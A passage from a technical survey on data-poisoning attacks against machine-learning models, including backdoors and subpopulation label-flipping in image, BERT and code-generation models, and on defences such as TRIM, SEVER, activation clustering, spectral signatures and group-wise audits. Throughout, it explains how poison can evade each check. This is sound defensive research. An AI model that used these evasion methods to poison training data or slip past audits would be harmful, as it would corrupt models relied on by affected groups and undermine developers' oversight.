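A developer with a trustworthy earlier model can get a more precise comparison by testing both models on the same records. Suppose ordinary retraining fixes 100 old errors and introduces 100 new ones. The difference between the two models' error totals then has a standard deviation of about 14 errors, and the attack's 25 extra errors are 1.8 times that. An increase of this size is suspicious but not conclusive, and the comparison depends on the earlier model being clean.

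### Label and feature counts

A check on label frequencies has the same weakness. For example, a training set might have 100,000 records, half of them positive, including a group of 500 of which only 25 (5%) are positive. An attacker then adds 500 records that resemble the group and labels them all positive.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels in the whole dataset | 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) | 50,500 of 100,500 (50.25%) |
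| Positive labels in the group | 25 of 500 (5%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) |

In a random sample of this size, the positive share has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so a shift of 0.25 points is unremarkable. The attacker can also cancel the shift by adding 500 correctly labelled negative records from outside the group, which returns the share to exactly 50%.

The attack also doubles the number of records in the group. If a single recorded value identifies the group, such as a rare occupation, counting that value would reveal the change to anyone who knew to expect about 500. The change is harder to notice if the group is defined by a combination of common features. For example, a feature that half of all records share would go from 50% to at most 50.25%. And if the attacker flips existing labels instead of adding records, every feature count stays the same.

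### Means, covariances and distributions

Adding 0.5% poison moves each feature's mean about 0.5% of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned records' mean. Suppose a developer compares the new data with a trusted batch of the same size, about 100,000 records. If the poisoned records average one standard deviation above the clean mean, the shift is about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If they average three standard deviations above it, the shift is about 3.3 standard errors.

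Variances and covariances change with the square of the distance from the mean, so they detect unusual groups better. If the data are normally distributed and the poisoned records have the same spread as the rest, poisoned records centred one standard deviation from the mean raise the variance by 0.5%, which is less than one standard error. At three standard deviations, they raise it by 4.5%, or about seven standard errors. Covariances can also reveal the associative poisoning described earlier.

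An attacker who can invent features may be able to imitate these statistics. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attack on linear regression that draws features from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance estimated from the training data. The attack then rounds each feature to its lowest or highest possible value, where poisoned points do the most damage. The rounding must change the covariance somewhat, so the imitation is imperfect.

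The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of one feature in two batches. It computes the share of records at or below each value in each batch and reports the largest difference between the two shares. Poison that makes up 0.5% of a batch can shift this difference by at most 0.5 percentage points. With two batches of 100,000 records, the difference must reach about 0.6 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even poison at the extreme end of a feature's range would often pass.

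### Tests for dataset shift

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares methods for detecting dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. A developer could use the same methods to compare a new training batch with an older, trusted one.

Most of the methods first compress each record into a few numbers and then test whether those numbers have the same distribution in both batches. The researchers tried four kinds of test:

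- Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each number separately, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests;
- maximum mean discrepancy, which considers all the numbers jointly and compares the similarity of records within each batch with their similarity across batches;
- a chi-squared test on how often a classifier predicts each class;
- a classifier trained to tell the two batches apart, with a test of whether it does better than chance.

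The best method overall used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. The table shows how often this method detected artificial shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, such as noise, rotation or missing classes.

| Share of records affected | 100 new records | 1,000 new records | 10,000 new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
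| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that shifts affecting 10% of the records are hard to detect and that outlier detection may work better for them. Ten percent is 20 times the poisoning rate in the example above. When they removed images of a single class, which resembles a change in one group's frequency, this method detected the change 40% of the time with 1,000 new records and 70% with 10,000.

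These tests use only the inputs, so they can't detect label flips, however many there are. Rabanser and colleagues say their approach isn't a defence against worst-case attacks. Compression maps many different inputs to the same few numbers, so the input distribution can change while the compressed distribution stays the same.

A very sensitive test also detects harmless differences. The tests found a significant shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Investigating every result like this would waste a lot of a developer's time.

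A later method replaces the compressed numbers with concepts people can understand and ranks the concepts by how much they have changed. According to *Failing Conceptually* (2021), it detects shifts at least as accurately as the earlier methods. If the attacked group matches one of the concepts, a developer could also use the ranking to decide where to look.

Adding records to a dataset changes its distribution slightly, and whether anyone can measure the change depends on the size of the attack, the size of the dataset and how unusual the targeted group is. Xu and colleagues write that targeted attacks leave no trace at the distribution level, which is close to true for the single-image attacks they study but too strong for subpopulation attacks in general.

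### When aggregate checks work

The same arithmetic shows which attacks an aggregate check should catch. With 10,000 test records, a baseline error of 5% and the alarm threshold used above, a developer has an 80% chance of noticing a rise in overall error of about 0.55 points. If T is 50 points and C is zero, the group must make up at least 1.1% of the test data to cause a rise that large. Variation between training runs increases the necessary share, perhaps to several percent.

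An attack on a large group can also show up in the label counts. For example, if an attacker reaches α = 1 against half of a balanced dataset by adding only positive records, the positive share rises from 50% to 67%, which anyone checking the counts would notice.

Heavy collateral damage shows up in the overall error even when the targeted group is tiny, because two points of collateral damage then add almost two points to that error.

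### Filters that score individual records

A developer can also try to find the poisoned records themselves. Filters that do this, including the five that Koh and colleagues evaded, score each record individually, so they fail when the poisoned records have ordinary scores. A larger test set can't fix this, though it can make overall accuracy more sensitive to a subpopulation attack.

TRIM and SEVER were both designed to protect a model's overall performance. *Manipulating Machine Learning* introduced TRIM for linear regression. The defender estimates the number of poisoned records, m, and then takes these steps:

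1. Train a model on a random subset that leaves out m records.
2. Calculate the loss of every record under that model.
3. Leave out the m records with the highest losses and train again on the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

TRIM has a mathematical guarantee if it finds the best possible subset. For ordinary linear regression on n clean records, the model's average squared error on some set of (1 − ε)n of them is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the error of a cleanly trained model on all n. With 0.5% poison (ε = 0.005), the error on that set is at most about 0.5% higher.

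The guarantee doesn't cover the other εn clean records. If the targeted group has g records, εn equals αg, so at α = 1 the uncovered records could be the entire group. *Manipulating Machine Learning* requires most of the training data to be clean, but a dataset can meet this requirement even if a group within it does not.

TRIM also needs a good estimate of m. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimated poisoning rates from 0% to 10%. Test error increased both when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean records.

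*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) scores records by their gradients, which show how each record would change the model's parameters, instead of by their losses. To have a large effect, poisoned records need strong gradients that point in a similar direction. The method trains a model, subtracts the average gradient from each record's gradient, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It removes the records whose differences extend furthest in that direction, then retrains and repeats.

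SEVER did well at its intended task. When the researchers used the attack methods of Koh and colleagues to add 1% poison to the Enron spam data, the error with SEVER never exceeded 7.4%, compared with 3% without poison. The strongest attacks on other defences produced errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, a few attacks raised the error with SEVER to as much as 13.5%, because the model classified some of the poisoned records correctly, which gave them gradients of zero. SEVER could detect these records only after it had removed other poisoned records. A third round of removal brought the error back to at most 7.4%.

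SEVER's guarantee concerns the average gradient over the whole distribution, and it allows an error proportional to √ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. A group contributes to that average in proportion to its share of the data, π. If ε and π are both 0.5%, √ε is about 0.07, or 14 times π, so the guarantee can hold even when the model is badly wrong about the group.

### Filters designed for backdoors

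Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned records among those that share a label. Both use the internal representations of a network trained on the suspect data.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. The network recognises a genuine image of the target class by that class's features, but a backdoored image by the trigger and features of its original class. The method takes each image's activations in the last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and uses k-means to divide each class into two clusters. In a poisoned class, one cluster should contain most of the poisoned images. But k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether either cluster is suspicious.

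Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use a calculation similar to SEVER's. For each class, they subtract the average representation and find the direction in which the records vary most. A record's score is the square of its position along that direction. If they expect at most n poisoned records, they remove the 1.5n highest-scoring records and retrain the network.

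Their theory shows when this is certain to work. Let q be the share of a class's records that are poisoned, and let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of both the clean and the poisoned records in any direction. The method can separate the two if the distance between their means is at least

σ√(6/q).

This distance is about 11σ if 5% of the class is poisoned and 24σ if 1% is. The method can also succeed at smaller distances, but a handful of poisoned records is hard to find because the distance given by the formula grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

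Backdoors can separate poisoned records widely from clean ones because a network learns to respond strongly to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues planted backdoors with as few as 250 images, 5% of one class. Filtering reduced the backdoor's success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. The same calculation on raw pixels could not detect the poison. A subpopulation attack has no trigger, so its poisoned records may stand out much less.

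### Results against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested all four filters on their label-flipping attacks. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned records, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table shows target damage, in percentage points, for four of the worst-hit groups of face photographs in UTKFace. The attacks used two poisoned records for every clean one, and the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network.

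| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM eliminated the damage to the first group but did not reduce it for the fourth. The apparent increase from 24 to 26 points is probably due to a single test photograph, since such groups have only about 40 photographs in the test set.

Averaged over the groups listed at each of three poisoning rates, TRIM removed 28% to 83% of the damage and SEVER removed 47% to 65%. But a developer can't assume from an average that a particular group is protected. On the IMDB film reviews, TRIM gave no benefit when the researchers retrained only the last parts of BERT, and reduced the damage by only about 8% when they retrained all of it.

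They tested the two backdoor filters on one attack per dataset.

| Dataset and filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
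| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

Activation clustering found every poisoned photograph in UTKFace, but it removed about 1,800 photographs to get rid of roughly 40. Losing so much clean data left the targeted group almost as badly off as before and raised the error on everyone else by 3.8 points. Small changes in the measured damage to the targeted group mean little, because one test photograph accounts for about three points.

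Removing a random 15% of the data would remove about 15% of the poison. Spectral signatures removed three times as much on UTKFace, but slightly less than random removal would on IMDB.

### How a filter can discard the true records

TRIM assumes that poisoned records have higher losses than clean ones. Within a small group, the reverse can be true.

Suppose a group has 20 correctly labelled records and 30 poisoned ones, and a model gives every member of the group the same prediction. Since 60% of the labels are false, the model learns to give the false label a probability of 0.6. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, so it is 0.51 for each poisoned record and 0.92 for each correct one. If the defender sets TRIM to remove 30 records, and records outside the group have low losses, TRIM removes all 20 correct records and 10 of the poisoned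 ones. Only false labels remain in the group, so the next model gives them an even higher probability and the correct records stay out.

With 10 poisoned records instead of 30, the false label gets a probability of only one third. Poisoned records then have a loss of 1.10 and true records have a loss of 0.41, so TRIM removes the poisoned ones.

Jagielski and colleagues showed this failure with logistic regression on artificial data. They created three groups of 20 points and added 30 poisoned points to one of them. TRIM flagged the genuine points as poisoned and made the damage worse, and SEVER had similar problems.

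The results on real photographs were less consistent. TRIM almost eliminated the damage to two of the four groups in the first table above, even though poisoned records outnumbered clean ones by two to one. This is probably because the model's predictions for each group also depended on photographs outside it. If similar photographs outside the group still pull those predictions towards the correct label, the poisoned records can keep higher losses than the clean ones even when they are the majority.

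### Newer evaluations

Tests from 2025 and 2026 also found that how well these filters work depends on the kind of poison and how much of it is in one class. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) covers models that turn written descriptions into Python code. The poisoned examples kept the original description but replaced secure code with a working, insecure version, so there was no trigger. They made up 5% to 20% of about 1,200 training examples.

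Improta measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are poisoned with the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. The best results were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both when 20% of the records were poisoned. Flagging every record would score 0.33 at that rate, so neither filter did much better than that. On clean data, one version of activation clustering flagged about 61% of the records.

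Semgrep, a code scanner that searches for known security flaws, scored 0.70 with 20% poison and 0.40 with 5%. Its advantage is that it checks the code for the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause, so it doesn't rely on the poison looking unusual. It still missed about 40% of the poisoned examples. Improta tested small models (the largest T5 version had 226 million parameters) and measured their general coding ability but not how often they wrote insecure code. The attack may therefore have been weak in some cases, which would also leave less of a trace for the first two filters to find.

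Tamang's 2026 tests used visible triggers, which should suit these filters. On small chest X-ray images, activation clustering caught more than 99% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate tested. The results on CIFAR-10 were very different. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for spectral signatures, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Poisoned share of CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share of the target class | Poison caught by activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
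|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |

The backdoor worked on 97% of test images at the highest rate. Activation clustering flagged nothing because Tamang added a rule that a cluster is suspicious only if it contains at most 35% of its class. The rule is meant to prevent false alarms, but it can also exclude a cluster that contains half the class. Even with the rule, the filter flagged 3% or more of the clean CIFAR-10 images in two of five runs, and none in the other three.

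Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures fail, but it is probably because of how the method calculates its scores. Suppose the clean and poisoned records in a class form two tight clusters a distance d apart, and a share q of the records is poisoned. The average then lies qd from the clean cluster and (1 − q)d from the poisoned one. The method squares these distances, so poisoned records score ((1 − q)/q)² times as high as clean ones. This ratio is about 100 when q is 9%, about 4 when it is 33%, and 1 when it is 50%, at which point the scores no longer distinguish the two groups. Above 50%, the clean records score higher, so the filter removes them first.

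## Testing a model group by group

A developer who measures each group's error rate separately can detect damage that barely changes the overall error rate. Suppose a group has 50 records in the test set, and an attack raises the model's error rate on it from 5% to 55%. The expected number of errors rises from 2.5 to 27.5. At the clean rate, the number of errors has a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1.54,

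so the 25 extra errors amount to about 16 standard deviations. In the overall error rate of a 10,000-record test set, the same 25 errors amount to little more than one.

### Many groups, few records

A developer who doesn't know which group is under attack has to test many. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 1,000 unharmed groups can produce about 50. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of groups, which gives 0.005% here. The developer then flags a group only if a clean model would have at most a 0.005% chance of making as many errors on it as the tested model did. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms across all the groups at or below 5%.

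A group of 50 records needs at least 11 errors to cross this threshold, and at an error rate of 55% it almost always has them. A group of 10 needs six, because the probability that a clean model makes five or more is 0.000064, just over the limit. At an error rate of 55%, a group of 10 has six or more errors only about half the time.

The table gives the chance of detection for attacks of three sizes, all starting from a clean error rate of 5%.

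| Test records in the group | Errors needed | Error rises to 55% | Error rises to 25% | Error rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 7 | 98% | 21% | 2% |
| 50 | 11 | Over 99.9% | 74% | 12% |
| 200 | 25 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Dividing a test set of 10,000 records into 200 equal groups leaves 50 records in each, but dividing it into 1,000 leaves only 10. Finer groups can therefore make an attack harder to detect. If the error on a group of 50 rises to 25%, a developer who tests all 50 records together detects the attack 74% of the time. A developer who splits them into five groups of 10 and tests each separately flags at least one group only about 9% of the time.

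Groups that are too coarse also hide damage. Suppose the attack raises the error rate to 55% on only 10 test records, and the developer tests them as part of a group of 50. With 200 groups, the threshold is 10 errors, and this group reaches it about 17% of the time.

A developer who can investigate some false alarms may prefer a looser threshold. With 10 records per group and no correction for the number of groups, three errors are enough to flag a group. This threshold detects a rise in a group's error rate to 55% about 97% of the time, but it also flags about a dozen of every 1,000 unharmed groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a compromise, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The procedure loosens the threshold as more groups look suspicious, so it helps little when an attacker has damaged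 only one.

When groups overlap, as "women" and "women over 60" do, dividing the significance threshold by the number of groups tends to be stricter than necessary. Such overlap is common. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data to estimate how much the results vary by chance. Its bounds hold for all groups in a collection at once, even if the collection is infinite.

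Real audits often have too few records to detect modest gaps between groups. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit of clinical risk models on synthetic patients. The audit had a 9% chance of detecting a five-point gap with 500 records per group, and a 73% chance with 8,000. The median group had 308 records. A five-point gap is a tenth of the rise in the opening example. The rate of missed cases is also calculated only from patients who have the disease, so fewer records count towards it. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of clinical model and found that only 57 of 156 patient subgroups were large enough for an adequately powered test. When an audit finds no harm in a small group, the test may have been too weak to detect it.

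### Recall for each class

Classes are the easiest groups to test because the labels already define them. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the records with that combination. A class's row gives its recall, and its column gives its precision, the share of records predicted to be in the class that really are.

In the truck experiment, one poisoned network probably classified 37 of 39 test trucks as cars. This failure is obvious in the truck row of the confusion matrix but barely visible in the car column, where 37 trucks among more than 1,000 predicted cars lower precision by only about three points. A developer therefore has to check the recall of every class, including the rare ones.

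*Poisoned Acoustics* lists per-class scores and confusion matrices as controls that catch the label-flipping attack but not the backdoor. But a confusion matrix would have caught the paper's backdoor too, because the backdoored network misclassified trucks even without the trigger.

Per-class recall is still an average over all the examples in the class. If a subgroup makes up 5% of a class and recall on it falls from 95% to 45%, the class's recall falls by only 2.5 points.

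### Failing subgroups inside a class

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied hidden stratification, their term for unrecognised subgroups within a class. One of their examples is a network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

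The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected those cases. They were also less urgent, because doctors had already treated them. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as evidence of a collapsed lung.

A hip-fracture detector had a similar problem. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the femur (cervical fractures). These figures mean that about seven of the 12 missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

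The closest natural parallel to a label-flipping attack comes from MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". According to a radiologist who reviewed a sample, the original labels marked only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A network trained on MURA scored 0.76 on this disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Wrong labels may not be the only cause, because the signs of the disease are also subtle.

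Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subgroups:

- Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test data. This takes a lot of work, and the experts may leave one out.
- A person can look through the model's errors for a pattern. This doesn't require a list, but the reviewer may overlook rare subgroups.
- An algorithm can cluster the records in a class and compare the clusters' error rates. This takes less work but fails if the subgroup doesn't form a distinct cluster.

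K-means clustering split the chest X-rays into a high-error cluster, where 17% of the images had a drain, and a low-error cluster, where 84% did. A reviewer would probably have spotted the difference. On MURA, the two clusters contained similar proportions of the known subgroups, so comparing them revealed little.

### Combining recorded features

If the test data include features such as age or occupation, a developer can define slices by combining them. Testing one feature at a time can miss differences between these slices. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so testing race and gender separately would show no difference.

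The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 9,120 ways to choose three features and fix a value for each. *CASPER* (2026) describes a tool, Slice Finder, that can search these combinations in two ways. The first trains a decision tree to divide the records into non-overlapping slices, then looks for slices where the model does badly. The second searches a lattice of combinations, which can overlap. It tests each combination for statistical significance and skips branches not worth exploring. A tree that chooses one feature at a time could miss the pattern in the race and gender example, because neither feature is informative until the tree has split on the other.

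Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient search can always tell an auditor whether a model treats any group in a large family differently from the population as a whole. The family might be all groups that combinations of attributes can define, or all groups on one side of a linear boundary.

The proof treats auditing as a prediction problem. If a classifier accepts an unusually large share of some group, then the rule "accepted if in the group, rejected otherwise" predicts its decisions better than chance, and any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with an unusual acceptance rate. Finding such a group is therefore about as hard as finding such a rule, which is called weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem for either family.

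This is a worst-case result. A developer with a short list of groups can test each one, and ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used regression to audit classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and found that standard training had produced classifiers that treated some subgroups unfairly.

Their definition of unfairness also lets a model treat small groups very differently. It multiplies the difference in treatment by the group's share of the population and requires the result to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a model passes for a group with a 0.5% share even when the difference is 100 percentage points, because 0.005 × 1 is 0.005. An auditor looking for subpopulation attacks would need a much lower limit, which requires more test data.

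Developers can group data only by combinations of features that someone has recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises them to mark out the relevant subsets in the test data, which requires information such as patient demographics and the scanner used. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, for example, mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities that involved distorted breast tissue. Race and breast density had no significant association with missed cases, so an audit by those two features alone would have overlooked the problem.

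### Searching for groups nobody has named

Slice-discovery methods look for groups of records that resemble one another and on which the model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced one that works on images and other data without recorded features. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A pretrained model such as CLIP converts each record into a list of numbers. CLIP does the same for text, so that a photograph and a matching description get similar numbers.
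2. **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the records into slices. It assumes that the members of a slice have similar embeddings, similar true labels and similar predictions. This encourages slices with one type of error, such as photographs of empty skies that a bird detector labels "bird".
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in each slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. From a long list of phrases, it picks the one whose embedding best matches the result.

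Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with at least one known group on which a model did badly. Domino identified the group in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On natural images, its top-ranked description was the name of the group in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on why the model failed. The researchers warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security. The warning is reasonable, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known failures.

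With trained image classifiers, the classifier's own internal representation did nearly 15 percentage points worse than general-purpose embeddings on the researchers' measure. One possible reason is that training teaches networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. If a failure depends on a subtle difference in how a machine took the X-ray, the internal representation may no longer contain that difference.

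Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a network that first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Their method also has three steps:

1. It takes the records that the network misclassified and changes one predicted concept at a time. The concepts that most affect the predicted class go on a list of likely causes.
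2. It clusters the misclassified records by their scores on these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share the same concept errors.
3. For each cluster, it changes the concepts again to see which ones most affect whether a record belongs there. These become the cluster's description.

On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the method found a failure that the researchers hadn't planted. The network often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it gave the sum as 5 instead of 6.

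Konforti and colleagues measured success with precision at 10. For each known failing group, they took the best-matching discovered slice and calculated the fraction of its ten most typical members that belonged to the group. CB-SLICE scored 0.78 to 1.00 across four datasets and two training methods, while Domino scored 0.41 to 0.86 on the same networks. These scores aren't comparable with Domino's 36%, which is a percentage of settings.

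Precision at 10 also doesn't show how much of a failing group a method finds. A slice could score 1.00 with ten correct records and miss hundreds of others. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers rely on this kind of measure because a method may split one true group into several slices or merge several groups into one slice, so recall depends on how they match slices to groups. CB-SLICE also needs a specially trained network and concept labels that describe the failure.

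### Natural failures and deliberate attacks

The medical examples are natural failures, and neither slice-discovery study tested a deliberate attack. Some of Domino's settings had wrong labels in one group, but the errors were random and affected between 1% and 30% of the group. The CB-SLICE tests used misleading correlations and rare combinations in the training data. The reported success rates may therefore overstate or understate how well these methods detect poisoning. A strong label-flipping attack produces many errors of the same type, which should make a slice easier to find, but an attacker can choose a group that the developer is unlikely to test.

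The direct evidence on poisoning comes from researchers who already knew which group to examine. In the face-recognition attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the error rate on the worst-hit cluster, which had about 25 test images, rose by 50 percentage points. If a developer tested the same 100 clusters and expected an error rate of 5%, seven errors in this cluster would be enough to flag it. At an error rate of 55%, the cluster would have at least seven errors more than 99% of the time. This assumes that the developer's clusters match the attacker's, which the experiments didn't test.

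A developer has one advantage in finding these groups, because clustering worked best for the attackers when they used the victim's own type of network, which the developer always has. But the poisoned training may have changed how that network represents the group, so it could be safer to also cluster with an earlier, trusted model.

### When the test labels are false

All these methods compare predictions with labels, so their main weakness is that they need correct test labels. If the developer collects the data from a poisoned source and splits them at random, the false labels end up in the test set too.

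Suppose there are two possible labels, a model's true error rate on a group is e, and a share r of the group's test labels are false. If the false labels are unrelated to which records the model gets wrong, the measured error rate is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r.

The table compares a clean model that gets 5% of the group wrong with a poisoned model that gets 95% wrong.

| False labels in the group's test data | Measured error, clean model | Measured error, poisoned model |
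|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 65% | 35% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% |

If an attacker adds two false records for every correct one, two thirds of the group's labels are false, and the poisoned model appears to be better than a clean one. Replacing it with a clean model would raise the measured error from 35% to 65%. An error rate of 35% is still high enough to attract attention, so a developer can tell from the test that something is wrong with the group, but not which labels are correct. The poisoned model appears to work well only when nearly all of the group's test labels are false.

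Slice discovery has the same problem. Domino forms its slices using the labels supplied as ground truth, so if those labels are wrong, it can treat correct predictions as errors.

The obvious solution is a validation set whose labels the developer has checked independently. Much of the research on trusted data is about defences that use it as a reference for finding poisoned data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) showed how fragile some of these defences are. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Random guessing would have caught half. Group-level testing is much less sensitive to such contamination, because one false label in a group of 50 changes the error count by only one.

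Most subpopulation attacks change labels, and people are fairly good at spotting this. Zeng and colleagues had professional annotators inspect data from a range of attacks. The annotators missed some records with changed labels but were much better at finding them than automated tools. Han and colleagues note that the same annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned records in which only the features had changed, so a validation set checked by eye could still contain such records.

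The work of checking records grows in proportion to their number. Han and colleagues found that existing defences require between 100 and 10,000 verified examples, which they consider impractical in many cases. Testing small groups can take even more. To get 50 records from a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, a developer who samples at random has to check about 10,000 records, which takes 167 hours at one minute each. If the group makes up 0.1%, the developer has to check about 50,000. A developer who knows which group to test, and can identify its members without relying on the labels, needs to check only 50.

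The developer could save much of this work by using the unverified labels to flag groups with high error rates, then having people relabel only those groups. With a dozen flagged groups of 10 records each, people would relabel 120 records. This approach would miss any group whose test labels are almost all false, so the developer also needs to check some records from groups that appear to be fine.

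## Training methods and data records that limit the damage to a group

Testing each group separately reveals damage only after training. Developers can also try to limit the damage earlier by reducing the influence of poisoned examples, removing them, or keeping records that expose later changes to the data.

### Stopping corruption from spreading between groups

False records about one group can change a model's predictions for another. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) describes a learner that can only predict 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone. Suppose 5,010 of 10,000 training labels are 1, so the learner predicts 1. An attacker who changes 11 of those labels to 0 reverses the prediction for everyone, including groups whose records the attacker didn't change.

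An algorithm is multigroup robust if each group's average prediction shifts only in proportion to the corruption inside that group. The developer lists the groups in advance. For every group on the list, the definition requires that

π × (change in the group's average prediction) ≤ (L + R)/n + s.

Predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, and n is the number of clean training records. L is the change in the number of positive labels in the group, R is the number of records the attacker adds to or removes from the group, and s is a small allowance.

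For example, an attacker might change 200 labels from 0 to 1 in a group that has 2,000 of 10,000 records. L/n is then 0.02, so the group's average prediction may rise by 10 percentage points (0.02 divided by the group's share of 0.2), plus five times the allowance. If the attacker changes 200 labels in another group instead, only the allowance remains.

Training a separate model for each group would achieve this when the groups are few and don't overlap, but each model would have less data to learn from. The algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose starts with any trained model and corrects it:

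1. For each group, add up the differences between the predictions and the training labels, and divide by the total number of records.
2. If the result for some group is further from zero than a threshold t, shift all of that group's predictions by t towards the labels, without going below 0 or above 1.
3. Repeat until every group is within the threshold.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error on the training data by at least t², so the algorithm stops after at most 1/t² corrections. The final predictions are about right on average for every listed group, a property called multiaccuracy. The algorithm can use the poisoned training data to make these corrections because each group's target depends only on the labels inside that group.

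With enough data, the algorithm is multigroup robust with an allowance of about 4t, provided that the attacker doesn't greatly enlarge the dataset. But for six groups and a threshold of 0.01, the theorem requires more than 120 million training records. The largest dataset in the experiments had 43,589, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for how the method works at realistic sizes.

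The experiments used census data from Louisiana. In one, Hu and colleagues changed the labels of white men from low income to high income. Logistic regression and a small neural network then overestimated how often white women, Black men and Black women had high incomes, although those groups' records were unchanged. The correction kept the average predictions for these groups close to the true rates, with little effect on accuracy. It also worked when the attacker targeted white women by adding only mislabelled records of white men who resembled them. Decision trees hardly needed the correction because they could split the data by race and sex.

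Multigroup robustness offers little protection against an attacker who poisons the group's own records. Suppose all of a group's labels are 0, and the attacker adds one record labelled 1 for every two clean records. L/n and R/n are then each half of π, so the definition allows the average prediction to move from 0 to 1. Most of the subpopulation attacks by Jagielski and colleagues added at least this proportion of poison to the group.

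The definition also limits the average prediction, not the number of errors. If half of a group's labels are 1 and an attacker reverses every label, half are still 1. A model that gets every member of the group wrong would still satisfy the definition, because its average prediction is 50%.

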